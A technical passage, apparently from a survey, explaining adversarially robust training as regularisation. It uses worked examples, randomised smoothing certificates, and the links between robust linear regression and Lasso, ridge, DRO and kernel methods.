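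TRADES, a popular method for classifiers introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, has the same structure. It adds to the ordinary loss the largest difference between the prediction at a changed input and the prediction at the original one. The response appears only in the ordinary loss, so the second term measures only how much the prediction varies. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, studied the squared-loss version with equal weight on both terms. They compared it with a worst-case risk, the expected largest squared gap between the prediction at a changed input and the true regression function at the original input. They subtracted the noise variance from the TRADES objective and proved that the worst-case risk is between one fifth and two times the remainder. A function that makes one of these quantities small therefore makes the other small,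 although the two may have different minimisers.

Computing the largest change is as hard as the original inner maximisation. Lange and colleagues point out that finding the range of a polynomial over a ball is NP-hard in the worst case. They avoid this search by fitting a polynomial Q(x, a) with an extra coordinate a, which stands roughly for distance, and requiring that Q change with x no faster than it rises with a. If this holds everywhere, no point within distance r of x can have a value above Q(x, r) or below Q(x, −r), so Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) bounds the range. The algorithm keeps this difference small on average while fitting the data, and it allows small violations of the requirement.

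For inputs with a Gaussian distribution, they proved that the resulting classifier has a small boundary volume and an error close to the lowest possible among classifiers whose boundary volume grows at most in proportion to the radius. The result is theoretical, because even in the favourable case the running time is the number of covariates raised to a power of about K²/η², where K is the allowed growth rate of the boundary volume and η is the excess error. With K = 1 and η = 0.1, that power is of the order of 100.

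### Three examples on a line

We can calculate exactly how much smoothing a fixed response produces in small data sets with one covariate, if the loss is squared error and the function can take any shape.

With training points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and ε = 0.3, the neighbourhoods are the intervals from −0.3 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 1.3. These do not overlap, so a function can equal 0 on the left interval and 1 on the right one, which gives it a robust loss of zero. It must then rise from 0 to 1 between 0.3 and 0.7, so its slope is at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 somewhere. The straight line f(x) = x also passes through both points and has a slope of 1 everywhere, but its worst loss is 0.09 at each point. Robust ERM therefore selects a function that is flatter near the data than this line but has a larger Lipschitz constant overall.

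The effect grows with the radius because the climb has to fit into a gap of width 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.45, the slope must reach 10. The objective places no other limit on the function inside the gap, so the function could jump or oscillate there without increasing the loss. Only a flexible model can behave this way. Among straight lines, f(x) = x still has the lowest average worst loss at ε = 0.3.

If ε is raised to 0.6 for the same two points, the neighbourhoods run from −0.6 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 1.6, and overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. An input in the overlap has two responses to match, 0 and 1. If the function has the value v at such an input, the worst losses for the two points are at least v² and (1 − v)², and the average of these bounds is smallest at v = 1/2. The lowest possible robust loss is therefore 0.25, and every function that achieves it equals 1/2 on the whole overlap.

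Outside the overlap, the function is only loosely fixed. The worst loss at each training point is already 0.25, so any prediction within 1/2 of the response does not increase it. The constant function 1/2 is one solution, with an ordinary loss of 0.25 and an increment of zero. Another is the step function that equals 0 up to 0.4, 1/2 on the overlap and 1 beyond 0.6. It fits both training points exactly, so its ordinary loss is zero and its increment is 0.25. A function that swings between −1/2 and 1/2 from −0.6 to 0.4 can achieve the same worst-case loss. Robust ERM therefore does not always make a function flat, even inside the neighbourhoods. Which solution a real model reaches depends on its form and how it is trained.

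Adding a third point, (2, 2), gives a less obvious result. With ε still 0.6, there are now overlaps from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 1.4 to 1.6. Let the function equal a on the left overlap and, by symmetry, 2 − a on the right one. The two end points each have a worst loss of a². The middle point is off by 1 − a on both sides, but its worst loss counts only the larger error, so it is (1 − a)² and not twice that. The sum to minimise is

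$$2a^2 + (1-a)^2,$$

which is smallest at a = 1/3. The overlap values are therefore 1/3 and 5/3, and the average worst loss is 2/9, or about 0.22.

Averaging the responses of the training points within reach would give 1/2 and 3/2 instead, with an average worst loss of 0.25. Robust ERM moves the overlap values closer to the end points because the middle point's worst loss counts only the larger of the errors on its two sides. The function must therefore rise by 4/3 between 0.6 and 1.4, while the averaged values differ by only 1. The solution also depends on distant data. The input 0.5 is 1.5 away from the new training point and outside its neighbourhood, yet adding that point changes the best prediction at 0.5 from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas a local average would not change.

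### Averages in place of maxima

Suppose training draws the change to each input at random instead of searching for the worst one. If k is the density of the random changes, the expected squared loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int (f(x)-y_i)^2 \, k(x-x_i)\, dx$$

When f can take any shape, the best value at each x can be found separately. It is the weighted mean of the responses, with the weights given by the density:

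$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_i k(x-x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i k(x-x_i)}$$

This is kernel regression, a standard smoothing method also called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. If the changes are uniform within the radius, the estimate is the plain average of the responses at data points within that radius, which gave the earlier values 1/2 and 3/2. With Gaussian changes of standard deviation 0.3, the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) give an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.25 at x = 0.4 and has a slope of about 2.8 in the middle. Kernel regression can also be steeper than the straight line joining two distant points, but it fixes the function's value wherever the density is positive.

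The two methods penalise variation in the predictions differently. At a single training point, the average squared loss over a neighbourhood is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions, and the variance does not depend on the response. The worst loss is (|m − y_i| + r)², where m is the midpoint of the range of predictions and r is half its width. Expanding the square gives the term 2r|m − y_i|, so the penalty on variation depends on the error and cannot be separated from it. If the predictions are spread evenly from 2 to 5 and the response is 3, the average loss is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and the worst loss is 4.

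The gap between the average and worst effect on the output widens as covariates are added. In the earlier example of a linear function of 784 pixels, the worst shift of 0.01 per pixel moved the output by 0.78. If each pixel shifts by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel and the output typically moves by only about 0.03. This helps to explain why Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave little protection against adversarial examples.

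Training on an average over neighbourhoods is older than robust training of neural networks. In *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000), Chapelle, Weston and colleagues observed that ordinary ERM treats inputs as if they could occur only at the n observed points. They replaced each point with a density around it, kept the response fixed, and minimised the expected loss, which they called the vicinal risk. Minimising this risk over unrestricted functions gives kernel methods such as the Parzen-window classifier. With linear functions and squared loss, it gives ridge regression, because Gaussian input noise of variance σ² adds σ² times the squared length of the weight vector to the expected loss.

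Chapelle and colleagues also describe a result of Tong and Koller in which an average behaves like a worst case. For a linear classifier with 0-1 loss, the average loss around a correctly classified example is the probability that noise carries it across the boundary. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, this probability is about 0.00003 for an example at distance 1 from the boundary, and more than 30,000 times smaller for one at distance 1.5. As the noise shrinks, only the nearest examples matter, and the best boundary is the one farthest from them. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, this is the boundary of a support vector machine. In Chapelle and colleagues' test on breast cancer data with 80 training examples, a support vector machine of this kind had an error rate of 5.4%, compared with 4.0% for one that tolerates some errors in training and 3.7% for vicinal risk with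 a density width adapted to each example.

*Adversarially Robust Kernel Smoothing* (Zhu, Nemmour and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches. Its method multiplies the loss at each possible input by a kernel weight that falls with distance from the training input, then takes the largest product where kernel smoothing would take an average. A loss of 4 at an input with weight 0.3 counts as 1.2. The largest product is at least as high as the average, and Zhu and colleagues use it because they want a guarantee when the data distribution shifts. The kernel width corresponds to the radius. The method becomes ordinary ERM as the width shrinks to zero, and guards against the worst input anywhere as the width grows without limit.

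### Randomised smoothing

Averaging can produce a worst-case guarantee if it takes place when the model makes a prediction. In randomised smoothing, one takes an existing classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify an input, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\delta)=c\big), \qquad \delta \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

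Lange and colleagues give an intuition for why this helps. A fragile classifier has many tiny regions where its answer changes. Random noise rarely lands in them, but an opponent can find one close to almost any input. These regions don't change a majority vote taken over a much larger area, because they cover too little of it.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far the vote can be trusted. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer of g cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

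$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With two classes the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when 90% of the noisy copies receive the same class and 1.16 when 99% do.

The two-class proof looks for the least favourable base classifier. Among all classifiers that give class A with probability p_A around x, the one that gives it least often around x + δ has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Moving the input by a distance ‖δ‖ brings it ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer to that boundary, so the probability of class A falls to

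$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

This stays above 1/2 when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A base classifier with such a boundary could exist, so p_A alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The proof assumes nothing about f, and this is the main difference from the flatness that robust ERM produces. In the first example on a line, the function could be arbitrarily steep between the neighbourhoods, whereas averaging over Gaussian noise limits the slope everywhere. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a function has values between 0 and 1, its average over noise with σ = 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.80, however jagged the original function is.

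Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance, usually 0.1%, of certifying an input wrongly. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. The noise can also erase real features. If a class occupies a band between two parallel boundaries less than about 1.35σ apart, most noisy copies land outside the band even when the input is at its centre, so the smoothed classifier never predicts that class. Lange and colleagues give this kind of band as the reason smoothing alone does not extend well beyond linear classifiers.

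The base classifier also has to classify noisy images correctly, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on inputs with added Gaussian noise and unchanged labels, which is a form of vicinal risk minimisation. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. That radius is small for such an image, since it allows a change of only about 4 brightness levels out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels.

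### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Salman and colleagues added a search step before the random noise used in training. For each training image, they looked for a nearby image x′ on which the smoothed classifier does badly, added Gaussian noise to x′, and trained the base classifier on the result with the original label. They searched with PGD, estimating the smoothed probabilities from one to eight noisy copies.

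Their search maximises the loss of the average prediction. Cohen and colleagues had suggested maximising the average of the losses, but found it ineffective. Suppose the base classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 on half of the noisy copies of one candidate image and 0.02 on the other half, while it gives 0.4 on every noisy copy of a second candidate. The average loss is 1.97 for the first image and 0.92 for the second, so a search on the average loss would choose the first. But the average probability of the correct class is 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the second does more damage to the smoothed classifier.

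The change raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, it rose from 61% to 73%, and to 81% with pre-training and extra unlabelled images. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates, because it trains the network on altered images without the noise that is added before the vote. The guarantee still comes entirely from the smoothing, and adversarial training only makes the base classifier's votes more consistent.

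Later work found that a good denoiser can do much of the same job. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) passed images through a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise, before a standard classifier. Neither network was trained for robustness, yet the combination certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. It did less well at large radii, where the denoiser has to fill in more of the image.

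Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) returned to worst-case training in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. Denoised images differ from real ones when the diffusion model misjudges the noise, so the researchers searched for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising. They then fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting denoised images, with the labels unchanged. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at three ℓ2 radii, along with the standard accuracy of the model used at the smallest radius.

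| Method | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues: random noise in training | 67% | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues: worst-case search plus noise | 65% | 56% | 37% | 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues: denoiser, no robust training | 82.8% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues: denoiser plus worst-case noise | 79% | 74% | 56% | 29% |

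The classifiers differ in size, so comparing the rows does not isolate the effect of the search. Hedayatnia and colleagues also fine-tuned the same classifier on random noise, and it certified 68% at radius 0.5, six points less than with worst-case noise. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, too few to measure a six-point gap precisely. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the gain at the same radius was similar, from 57.0% to 62.8%, which makes it more credible that the search helps.

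Recent work has also tried to reduce the computation needed for the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a local linear approximation of the network, and certifies images nearly ten times faster. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses no noise. It builds a network from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most 1. If there are two classes and the sign of the score gives the prediction, a score of 0.7 guarantees with certainty, from a single run of the network, that the prediction is the same for every input within a distance of 0.7. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had fewer than 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues trained versions with one to two billion, and certified accuracy on ImageNet continued to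 rise with size.

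## Linear and kernel models: the worst case as a norm penalty

A linear model predicts the response as a weighted sum of the covariates, x·β, where β is the vector of coefficients. For this model the inner maximisation has an exact solution, so training does not have to search for the worst case. The solution contains a penalty on the size of β, which makes linear models the strongest case for reading robust ERM as regularisation.

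### The dual-norm identity

An opponent can push a linear prediction up or down by at most ε times the dual norm of its coefficients. The predictions in the neighbourhood therefore range from x·β − ε‖β‖\* to x·β + ε‖β‖\*, and the squared error is highest at the end farther from y:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \big(y-(x+\delta)\cdot\beta\big)^2 = \big(|y-x\cdot\beta| + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2$$

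*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) used this identity to compare robust training with older forms of regularisation. For the earlier function 3x₁ − 4x₂, an error of 1 and a radius of 0.1 give a worst-case loss of 2.25 for ℓ2 perturbations and 2.89 for ℓ∞ perturbations.

Averaging over the training set and expanding the square gives

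$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\, a\, \|\beta\|_* \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$$

where e_i is the error on example i and a is the average of the absolute errors |e_i|. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the other two grow with the norm of β. Because the middle term multiplies the norm by the average error, the penalty becomes lighter as the fit improves.

Other convex losses behave similarly, since a convex loss is highest at one end of the range of predictions. In classification, let y be 1 or −1 and let the sign of x·β give the predicted class. The margin y(x·β) is then positive when the prediction is correct. The hinge and logistic losses fall as the margin rises, so the opponent lowers the margin as far as possible, by ε‖β‖\*. The worst losses are

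$$\text{hinge: } \max\big(0,\; 1-y(x\cdot\beta)+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big), \qquad \text{logistic: } \ln\big(1+e^{-y(x\cdot\beta)+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*}\big)$$

The norm now sits inside the loss, so its effect varies between examples. If ε‖β‖\* is 0.5, then for an example with a margin of 3, the hinge loss stays at zero and the logistic loss rises by only 0.03. At a margin of −3, the hinge loss rises by 0.5 and the logistic loss by 0.48. The penalty therefore comes mostly from examples the classifier gets wrong or only just gets right.

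### Lasso-like and ridge-like solutions

Ridge regression and lasso are standard methods that add a fixed penalty, with strength λ, to the average squared error. Ridge regression adds λ‖β‖₂², which shrinks all the coefficients. Lasso adds λ‖β‖₁, which also sets some of them to exactly zero, so the model uses only some of the covariates.

Robust training with an ℓ∞ neighbourhood penalises the ℓ1 norm and gives Lasso-like solutions. An ℓ∞ opponent can move every covariate by ε at once, so a coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.1ε to the possible movement of the prediction, whatever the other coefficients are. A covariate enters the model only if it reduces the errors enough to offset this addition. An ℓ2 opponent must divide a total length of ε among the covariates. Changing β from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) raises its ℓ2 norm only from 1 to about 1.005, so even a slightly useful covariate receives a small coefficient,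 as in ridge regression.

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared ℓ∞ and ℓ2 adversarial training with Lasso and ridge regression on the Diabetes dataset, which records ten variables for 442 patients and how far their disease had progressed a year later. They tracked each coefficient over a wide range of radii and penalties. The coefficient paths for ℓ∞ training and Lasso were almost indistinguishable. Those for ℓ2 training resembled the ridge paths until the radius reached about 0.32. At that radius all ten coefficients dropped to zero, whereas ridge coefficients only approach zero gradually.

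Ribeiro and colleagues later proved where the drop must occur. All the coefficients are zero exactly when

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\|\sum_i y_i x_i\|}{\sum_i |y_i|}$$

with the numerator measured in the norm that defines the neighbourhood.

They also explained why the paths are so close. In the Diabetes comparison the responses are positive and each covariate has a mean of zero, so the predictions x·β also average zero. If the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its response, the average absolute error equals the average response, so the penalty depends on β only through its norm. Every ℓ∞ solution in this range is also a Lasso solution for some λ, and every ℓ2 solution is a ridge solution, although no simple formula converts ε into λ. When the covariates are distributed symmetrically around zero, a similar equivalence holds approximately without these conditions on the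 responses and coefficients.

In ℓ∞ training, noisier responses raise the average error and therefore the penalty, so the radius that guarantees a low prediction error does not depend on the noise level. With Lasso, the corresponding λ is proportional to the noise, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by predicting a trait of wheat plants from genetic markers. They set the radius from random numbers, without tuning, and the model performed about as well as a Lasso whose λ they had chosen by cross-validation.

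### Exact fits below a threshold

Robust training differs from Lasso and ridge when there are more covariates than examples. Many coefficient vectors then fit the training data exactly; these are called interpolators.

Take a single training example with x = (2, 1) and y = 2. With an ℓ∞ neighbourhood, the quantity to minimise is the square of

$$|2-2\beta_1-\beta_2| + \varepsilon(|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|)$$

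Starting from zero, each unit of β₁ reduces the error by 2 and adds ε to the penalty. A unit of β₂ adds the same penalty but reduces the error by only 1. If ε is below 2, the solution is therefore β = (1, 0), where β₁ alone has brought the error to zero. If ε is above 2, any increase adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error, so the solution is (0, 0).

With an ℓ2 neighbourhood, the most efficient direction for β is that of x itself. A unit step in this direction reduces the error by √5, or about 2.24, so the solution is the exact fit (0.8, 0.4) up to that radius and zero beyond it. Ridge and Lasso instead shrink the coefficients at once:

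| Method | ε or λ = 0.1 | ε or λ = 1 | ε or λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training, ℓ∞ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Lasso | (0.99, 0) | (0.88, 0) | (0.63, 0) |
| Robust training, ℓ2 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) | (0, 0) |
| Ridge | (0.78, 0.39) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.5, 0.25) |

The difference comes from the shape of the loss near an exact fit. If a prediction misses its response by a small amount η, the ordinary squared error rises only by η², so even a weak penalty causes a miss. The robust loss rises by about 2εη‖β‖\* as well, so a miss lowers it only if the norm shrinks enough to offset this increase.

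Ribeiro and colleagues proved the general result. Let X be the matrix with one row for each training input, and suppose that its n rows are linearly independent and that there are more covariates than rows. Robust training then gives the interpolator with the smallest dual norm if and only if the radius is at most

$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n\,\max_i|\hat\alpha_i|}, \qquad \hat\alpha = \arg\max_{\alpha}\; \alpha\cdot y \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \|X^\top\alpha\|\le 1$$

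A standard convex solver can compute this threshold. The entry α̂_i is the rate at which the smallest possible norm falls as the model is allowed to miss response i. The largest entry sets the threshold because missing that response reduces the norm fastest. In the single-point example, α̂ is 1/2 under ℓ∞ and 1/√5 under ℓ2, which gives thresholds of 2 and √5.

In simulations with 60 examples and 200 covariates, the training error of the robust models dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted radius, while the errors of ridge and Lasso declined smoothly. Below that radius, robust training only selects the smallest of the models that fit the data exactly, including any noise in the responses. This model can be a poor choice. In the wheat data with 1,000 genetic markers, well-tuned Lasso and ℓ∞ training clearly outperformed the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm, though the three became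 similar as the number of markers grew.

The minimum-norm interpolator is robust only against the kind of attack that matches its norm. Suppose 10,000 coefficients are all 0.01. Their ℓ2 norm is 1, but their ℓ1 norm is 100, so an ℓ∞ attack can move the prediction 100 times as far as an ℓ2 attack of the same radius. Larger models can also do worse after robust training. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) cites theoretical work on linear models and two-layer networks in which models with more parameters than data points had the lowest ordinary risk but not the lowest robust risk as attacks became stronger.

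### One budget per example or one for all

Robust ERM gives the opponent a separate budget for each example, so the opponent cannot move one input farther by leaving another alone. In distributionally robust optimisation, the opponent has a single budget to share across the data. It may choose any distribution within a fixed distance of the training data, and training minimises the expected loss under the worst such distribution.

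The distance is usually a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its order p determines how to combine the distances moved. Order 1 takes their average, order 2 their root mean square, and order ∞ the largest.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, put both kinds of budget into one formula. If only the covariates can move and p is at least 2, the worst expected squared error is

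$$\max_{t_i\ge 0}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(|e_i| + t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon$$

where t_i is the distance that example i moves. For p = ∞ every t_i can equal ε, which is robust ERM. For p = 2 the opponent does best by moving each example in proportion to its error, and the maximum is

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i e_i^2} + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2$$

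If the neighbourhood norm is ℓ∞, minimising this gives the square-root Lasso, which statisticians introduced in 2011 to avoid estimating the noise level.

Suppose two examples have errors of 0 and 2, and ε and ‖β‖\* both equal 1. With separate budgets, the worst losses are 1 and 9, which average 5. With a shared budget of order 2, the opponent leaves the first example alone and moves the second by √2, which raises the average to 5.83.

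Expanding both squares shows that the two objectives differ only in the middle term. Separate budgets multiply 2ε‖β‖\* by the average absolute error, and a shared budget of order 2 multiplies it by the root mean squared error. The root mean squared error is never smaller than the average absolute error, and the two are equal when all the errors have the same size. If a model fits 100 examples exactly and then misses one of them by η, the average absolute error rises by 0.01η but the root mean squared error rises by 0.1η. The miss increases the objective more under the shared budget, so the square-root Lasso usually keeps the exact fit up to a larger radius.

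The choice of p seems to matter less for accuracy. Stefansson and colleagues proved that the prediction error shrinks at the same rate for every p from 2 to ∞, again with a radius that does not depend on the noise level. In their simulations, the errors for p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞ all followed the predicted rates.

A shared budget can also make the inner search easier in nonlinear models. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) replaces the limit on movement with a penalty, so that the opponent maximises the loss minus γ times the squared distance moved. If the gradient of the loss changes gradually with the input and γ is large enough, this problem has a single maximum, which gradient ascent reaches quickly. A large γ allows only small movements, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate amounts of robustness. It also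 requires smooth activation functions, which excludes kinked ones such as ReLU that many networks use.

Results for one kind of budget carry over to the other when the radius ε is small. Piat, Fadili and colleagues proved in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization* that, under mild conditions on bounded data, the worst loss with a shared budget exceeds the worst loss with separate budgets by at most a constant times ε.

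### The Lipschitz bound

A looser form of the penalty exists for any model. If the loss, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant Λ, a change of size ε can raise it by at most εΛ. Averaging over the examples gives

$$\text{robust loss} \;\le\; \text{ordinary loss} + \varepsilon\Lambda$$

For linear regression with absolute error, the worst loss at each point is exactly |y − x·β| + ε‖β‖\*, and Λ is ‖β‖\*. Robust ERM is therefore the same as ordinary ERM with a fixed norm penalty.

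Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, showed that the bound is also exact for any loss that is convex in the input, if the opponent has a shared budget of order 1. Such an opponent can use the whole budget wherever the loss is steepest. If two examples have margins of 3 and 0 and ε‖β‖\* is 0.5, their ordinary hinge losses are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. An opponent with separate budgets raises the average only to 0.75, because moving the first example leaves its loss at 0. An opponent with a shared budget moves the second example twice as far and raises the average to 1, the value of the bound.

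For squared error, the loss gets steeper without limit as the error grows, so Λ is infinite unless the inputs are confined to a bounded region. Without that restriction, an opponent with a budget of order 1 could make the expected loss arbitrarily large by moving a tiny share of the data very far, which is why Stefansson and colleagues start at order 2.

When the loss is not convex in the input, the bound can be far too high. In the earlier example with training points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a radius of 0.3, a function can be flat in both neighbourhoods and rise between them with a constant slope of 2.5. Its robust loss is zero, but the bound is 1.5 because the squared loss for the response 0 reaches a slope of 5 near the top of the rise. A penalty on the Lipschitz constant therefore discourages steepness even outside the neighbourhoods, where steepness does not affect the robust loss.

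Cranko and colleagues found the bound fairly tight in a simulation with 100 functions, each a randomly weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on MNIST digits. These functions were not trained, so the test provides little evidence about models that can adapt to the neighbourhoods. For neural networks, computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard.

### Kernel models

Kernel methods extend the linear formula to curved functions. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. For example, the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²) equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Each kernel corresponds to a list of features φ(x), possibly infinite, such that k(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). A kernel model is linear in these features, and the norm of its coefficients, ‖f‖, is small when the function varies slowly. Kernel ridge regression penalises the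 square of this norm.

In October 2025, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the opponent change the features instead of the input. If the change has length at most ε, the worst squared error is

$$\big(|y-f(x)| + \varepsilon\|f\|\big)^2$$

They proved that this is at least as high as the worst error over all inputs whose features lie within ε of φ(x), so a low value guarantees that the error on those inputs is low too. For a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, a feature radius of 0.1 covers input changes of up to about 0.07. The paper's table of conversions gives a larger distance because it omits a square on the feature radius. The bound can be higher than necessary, because most points near φ(x) in feature space do not correspond to any input.

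The method also adapts to noise. Let σ be the size of the noise, R the norm of the true function and n the number of examples. With a radius proportional to 1/√n, the upper bound on the prediction error is roughly proportional to σR/√n. Kernel ridge regression has a similar bound only if λ matches the ratio σ/R. With a default λ, its bound is proportional to (σ² + R²)/√n, which is about ten times as large when σ is 0.1 and R is 1.

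The table shows test R² on Abalone, a standard regression dataset about shellfish. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, λ from cross-validation | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature changes, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature changes, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
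| Feature changes, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input changes, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default radius greatly improved robustness without lowering the score on unmodified data, while the largest radius gave more protection but lowered that score by a third. Training on input changes barely helped, even against attacks on the input. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues suggest that the feature version is easier to optimise because its inner maximum has a formula and the objective is convex. If so, the comparison reflects the difficulty of the input search more than any weakness in the input-based objective.

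An ordinary norm penalty may sometimes provide robustness by itself. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked kernel classifiers trained without robust methods and found them consistently more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks, by up to 40 percentage points on multiclass tasks. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the median image needed a larger change to fool a kernel logistic classifier than to fool an adversarially trained network. This did not hold on every dataset, and kernel ridge regression did badly under attack on Abalone. Yadav and colleagues also developed an approximate form of robust training that made kernel classifiers more robust still.

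### Ridge regression with a moving penalty

For the linear model, one can track the penalty during training. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each example, in the limit of very many covariates. The analysis assumes that the examples come from a normal distribution and that each is used only once, so it does not cover overfitting to a fixed training set.

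Let s be the root mean squared error and N the ℓ2 norm of β. For normally distributed errors, the average absolute error is about 0.80s. Substituting this into the expanded robust loss and differentiating shows that each robust update has, on average, the form of a ridge update with the penalty

$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon^2 + 0.80\,\varepsilon s/N}{1 + 0.80\,\varepsilon N/s}$$

and with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + 0.80εN/s. Take ε = 0.1 and N = 1. When s is 1, the penalty is 0.083 and the learning rate is 8% higher than its nominal value. When s has fallen to 0.1, the penalty is only 0.010 and the learning rate is 80% higher. The update thus moves from shrinking the coefficients towards fitting the data as the errors fall.

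Sabelli proved that as the number of covariates grows, the learning curve approaches the solution of a set of differential equations. If the ratio N/s converges to a constant, the coefficients approach the ridge regression solution with the corresponding λ. With λ = 0.1, training keeps 91% of the true coefficient in a direction where the inputs have a variance of 1, but only 9% where the variance is 0.01.

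The moving penalty also makes training harder to control. In ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant learning rate brings the coefficients steadily closer to the solution. Sabelli proved that no constant rate guarantees this for robust training, because the largest step that brings the coefficients closer shrinks to zero at the minimum of the robust loss.

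## Classifiers of any shape: the worst case as a boundary penalty

For linear models, the worst case adds a penalty on the norm of the coefficients. With two labels and 0-1 loss, there is also an exact penalty for classifiers of any shape, which applies to the boundary between the two predicted classes.

A classifier with labels 0 and 1 is fully described by the region A of inputs to which it assigns label 1. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2023), in *The geometry of adversarial training in binary classification*, proved that every such region satisfies

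$$\text{robust risk}(A) = \text{ordinary risk}(A) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$$

They call the quantity Per_ε(A) a nonlocal perimeter. The identity holds for any way of measuring distance between inputs.

### Counting the points near the boundary

The proof is a matter of counting. An example (x, 0) is a robust error if some input less than ε from x lies in A. Either x itself lies in A, which is an ordinary error, or x lies outside A, where the classifier is right, but less than ε away from it. The same holds for an example with label 1 if A and its complement Aᶜ change places. The robust risk is therefore the ordinary risk plus the probability that an example is correctly classified but lies less than ε from the other side of the boundary. Dividing that probability by ε gives the perimeter:

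$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big[P\big(y=0,\; x\notin A,\; \mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\big) + P\big(y=1,\; x\in A,\; \mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\big)\Big]$$

Lange and colleagues' boundary volume gives only an upper bound because it also counts inputs near the boundary that the classifier already gets wrong.

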